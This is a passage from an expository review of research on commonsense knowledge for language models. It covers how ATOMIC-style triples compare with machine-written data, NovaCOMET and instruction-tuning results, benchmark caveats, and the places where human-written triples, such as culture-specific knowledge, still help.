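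The student trained on GPT-3's unfiltered triples did worse than the one trained on human-written triples, and training on GPT-3's triples gave better results only after they were filtered. The comparison used the human-written triples unfiltered, although raters hadn't accepted about 13% of them. The critic that filtered GPT-3's triples was trained on the same kind of crowdworker judgement that decided the final scores, so its filtering may partly have trained the student to write the safe tails that raters like.

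People still contributed, but they supplied 100 events, a few solved examples and 10,000 yes-or-no judgements instead of 609,000 triples.

### From relations to questions

A knowledge model with seven relations can answer only seven kinds of question. *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) replaced the relation with a question in plain English, so each example has a context, a query and an inference. An OpenAI model wrote about 100,000 contexts for $40. ChatGPT then wrote questions and answers about them for $337, guided by ten sample contexts, each with ten handwritten question-and-answer pairs. The resulting dataset has 2.2 million entries and more than 800,000 different questions.

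The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on this data, hiding a random part of each example for the model to restore. The model can therefore supply an answer, a question that connects two events, or the missing middle of a story. The researchers also collected 20,000 human plausibility ratings. In some versions, they used these ratings either to filter the training data or to label it so that a user can ask for plausible output.

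They compared the model with general-purpose ones on 100 heads and relations from ATOMIC 2020. Human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gave these scores:

| Model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | None | 0.515 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | General instructions | 0.660 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | General instructions | 0.757 |
| NovaCOMET, 11 billion | Contexts, questions and answers | 0.847 |
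| Best NovaCOMET version with plausibility ratings | The same, plus ratings | 0.861 |

Alpaca is LLaMA after instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on many kinds of requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as for triples, with the request replacing the head and relation, and the answer replacing the tail. The model learns to answer the request instead of continuing the text in some other plausible way. Fine-tuning on triples taught the same thing, but only for a short list of relations. An instruction-tuned model handles "What does X need to do before adopting a cat?" like any other request.

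Instruction tuning raised LLaMA's score by about 0.14 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, whereas going from 7 to 13 billion without it added only 0.045. Each score is based on 100 examples, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but such a gain would be expected if LLaMA already encoded many of these facts and mostly needed to learn how to express them. The gain also fits Da and colleagues' result with 69 triples.

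NovaCOMET and Flan-T5 are both versions of T5 of the same size, so NovaCOMET's better results suggest that training on everyday statements still helped. NovaCOMET also did better at explaining events in stories and filling gaps in them. But it was trained on the output of ChatGPT, a stronger model, which may explain its lead more than the kind of statement it was trained on. The comparison also leaves out the older COMET models, so it doesn't show how much the change of format helped.

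The format of a test can affect a model's score as much as training does. On SocialIQA, the multiple-choice test written from ATOMIC, Flan-T5 scored 55.2% with an ordinary prompt. It scored 73.2% with a method that turned each question into statements and asked whether they were plausible. NovaCOMET's critic scored 77.1%, about 22 points above Flan-T5's first score and 4 above its second.

### Newer models on everyday knowledge

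Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Relations*, tested whether OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini could identify the ConceptNet relation between a head and a tail, such as "car" and "vehicle". The model saw examples of each relation but not its name. When it chose among five relations, its agreement with ConceptNet gave a kappa of 0.385, which corresponds to about half the answers being right if guessing gets a fifth right. When it chose among all the relations, kappa fell to 0.094, barely better than chance.

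Gawin and colleagues see a significant gap between the model and human-level understanding, but they didn't give people the test. ConceptNet also allows several relations between the same two things, and the model often answered IsA where ConceptNet had a different relation. Someone can know that cars are vehicles and still struggle to sort pairs into ConceptNet's categories, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

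Larger models don't reliably come closer to what people consider common sense. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with human opinion, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 80.4% and a version of GPT-4 scored 80.6%. Within a family of models, having ten times as many parameters was associated with a score about 9 points higher. Across 24 models, the scores had no significant correlation with how much users liked the models' answers in a large public comparison.

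A model can also write the commonsense statements it needs for a task and then use them. *Commonsense on Demand*, which found a large difference in quality between its two models' statements, also tested whether the statements help a model decide if one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if a woman is described as having a very big grin, one can infer that she hasn't just been shot, because people who have been shot usually show distress. The table gives accuracy on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and on ANLI, whose sentence pairs were written to fool models.

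| Test and model | No statement | Always with a statement | Statement used only if rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| ANLI, Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Adding a statement every time helped in two of the four cases and hurt in the other two. It made the models more likely to give a definite answer. On SNLI, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on contradictions rose from 48% to 69%, but its accuracy on pairs with no clear relationship fell from 96% to 74%. In one such pair, a woman helps a girl with an experiment. The added statement, that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, led the model to conclude that the woman was the girl's mother.

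Using only the helpful statements gained 4 to 8.5 points in every case, but no program could do this in practice, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the correct label when it rated each statement. It would naturally give a high rating to a statement that pointed to the right answer, so its ratings indicated when to trust the prediction. *Commonsense on Demand* presents this as an approximation to an oracle and acknowledges that such a signal is usually unavailable. The scores reported earlier for correct and wrong statements came from the same ratings. A true but unhelpful statement counted as wrong, so Llama's negative scores don't necessarily mean that most of its statements were false.

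None of those models is among today's strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the current leaders, on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four variants of the same task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and related variants. Part of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

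This exam tests much more than commonsense facts. Only 16 of the questions are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, while others involve counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, doing sums or following formatting rules. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions in general. But given four tries, the five best models succeeded at least once on every group. Their failures on these tasks were mostly due to inconsistency, which more facts would probably not fix.

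### The case that triples are obsolete

People were paid to write ATOMIC's triples because text left the facts out and models couldn't state them. Both reasons are weaker now than they were in 2018. A model wrote NovaCOMET's data for about 0.02 cents per entry, several hundred times less than the cost of a human-written triple, though that figure excludes the human ratings and the cost of training. As early as 2021, raters scored machine-written triples filtered by a critic model higher than human-written ones. Instruction tuning also lets models respond to any everyday question, including those no graph has a relation for.

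Triples also seem unsuited to fixing the errors that remain. Models recommend walking to the car wash even though they can correctly describe what a car wash is for, and they give the same familiar answer when "not" is added to a prompt. Training on a triple such as (wash car, xNeed, take car to car wash) repeats a fact the model can already give when asked, but doesn't teach it to use that fact when it is relevant.

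Researchers now often keep ATOMIC's relations but drop its triples and have a model supply the content. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prompts models with 12 of the relations to write new turns for 200 partial conversations. *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (2025) turns the relations into instructions for extracting triples from articles, such as finding two events where one "fails to happen because" of the other.

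The case is strongest for social knowledge in English, because that is mostly what these experiments tested. The seven relations in the 2021 work cover people's motives, reactions and obstacles. West and colleagues noticed that the generator behind NovaCOMET seemed to produce physical commonsense less naturally. Machine-written triples about what objects are made of might need more checking, though human-written triples on that subject also did badly.

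### Where triples still help

A small model that runs on a local computer can benefit from triples, whether people or another model wrote them. GPT-2 XL's score rose from 45.1% to 87.5% after fine-tuning on filtered triples from GPT-3, and it can run without sending conversations to a company's servers. That advantage has probably shrunk now that small instruction-tuned models are easy to obtain.

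Triples also let people inspect a model's training data. Anyone can search a graph for false or offensive statements, or for the answers to a test, but nobody outside the company can search a commercial model's training data this way. When West and colleagues examined the data for NovaCOMET, they found that some of the most frequent questions, such as "What time is it?", had little to do with the context. They could have deleted those entries and trained again. Gupta and colleagues' edits showed that correcting a fact inside a network is much less predictable. However, nobody can read two million entries, and a model trained on a clean graph may still write statements that aren't in it.

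Human judgements of triples are also useful for filtering training data and model output. VERA, a comparison model in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, was trained on about 7 million commonsense statements and directly estimates whether a new one is plausible. Judging triples is quicker than writing them, but agreement among the raters for NovaCOMET was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, and a single person judged most of the triples.

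Human authors are most clearly needed for subjects about which the teacher model has learned little. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write ATOMIC-style triples about daily life in five countries, in English and in the local language. Two native speakers per country judged whether each triple was correct and whether it was specific to the country. For England, they judged 97% of the triples correct and 40% specific to the country.

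| Country | Correct (English) | Correct (local language) | Specific (English) | Specific (local language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 85% | 81% | 59% |
| Egypt | 89% | 83% | 57% | 13% |
| Japan | 88% | 83% | 73% | 56% |
| Indonesia | 81% | 71% | 40% | 42% |

GPT-4o's Arabic triples were usually correct, but only 13% were specific to Egypt, so a graph can be mostly correct and still contain little local knowledge. Triples also didn't always combine into sensible chains. In English, 88% of the triples about Japan were correct, but only 43% of the longer chains built from such triples made sense as a sequence. Still, Tonga and colleagues found that adding the chains to smaller models' prompts improved the models' cultural reasoning and stories, most of all when the chains were in English.

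Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Indonesian all have a great deal of text online. A model would have far less text to draw on for a language like Ekpeye, in which the best model barely beat guessing on translated questions. A critic can't add the facts a model leaves out, so someone who lives where the language is spoken has to supply them. They don't have to write triples, since today's models can learn from ordinary questions and answers. But people leave out the obvious unless someone asks, as Kamath and colleagues found with captions. A list of relations is a practical way to ask what a person needs before an event, what could prevent it and how others will react.
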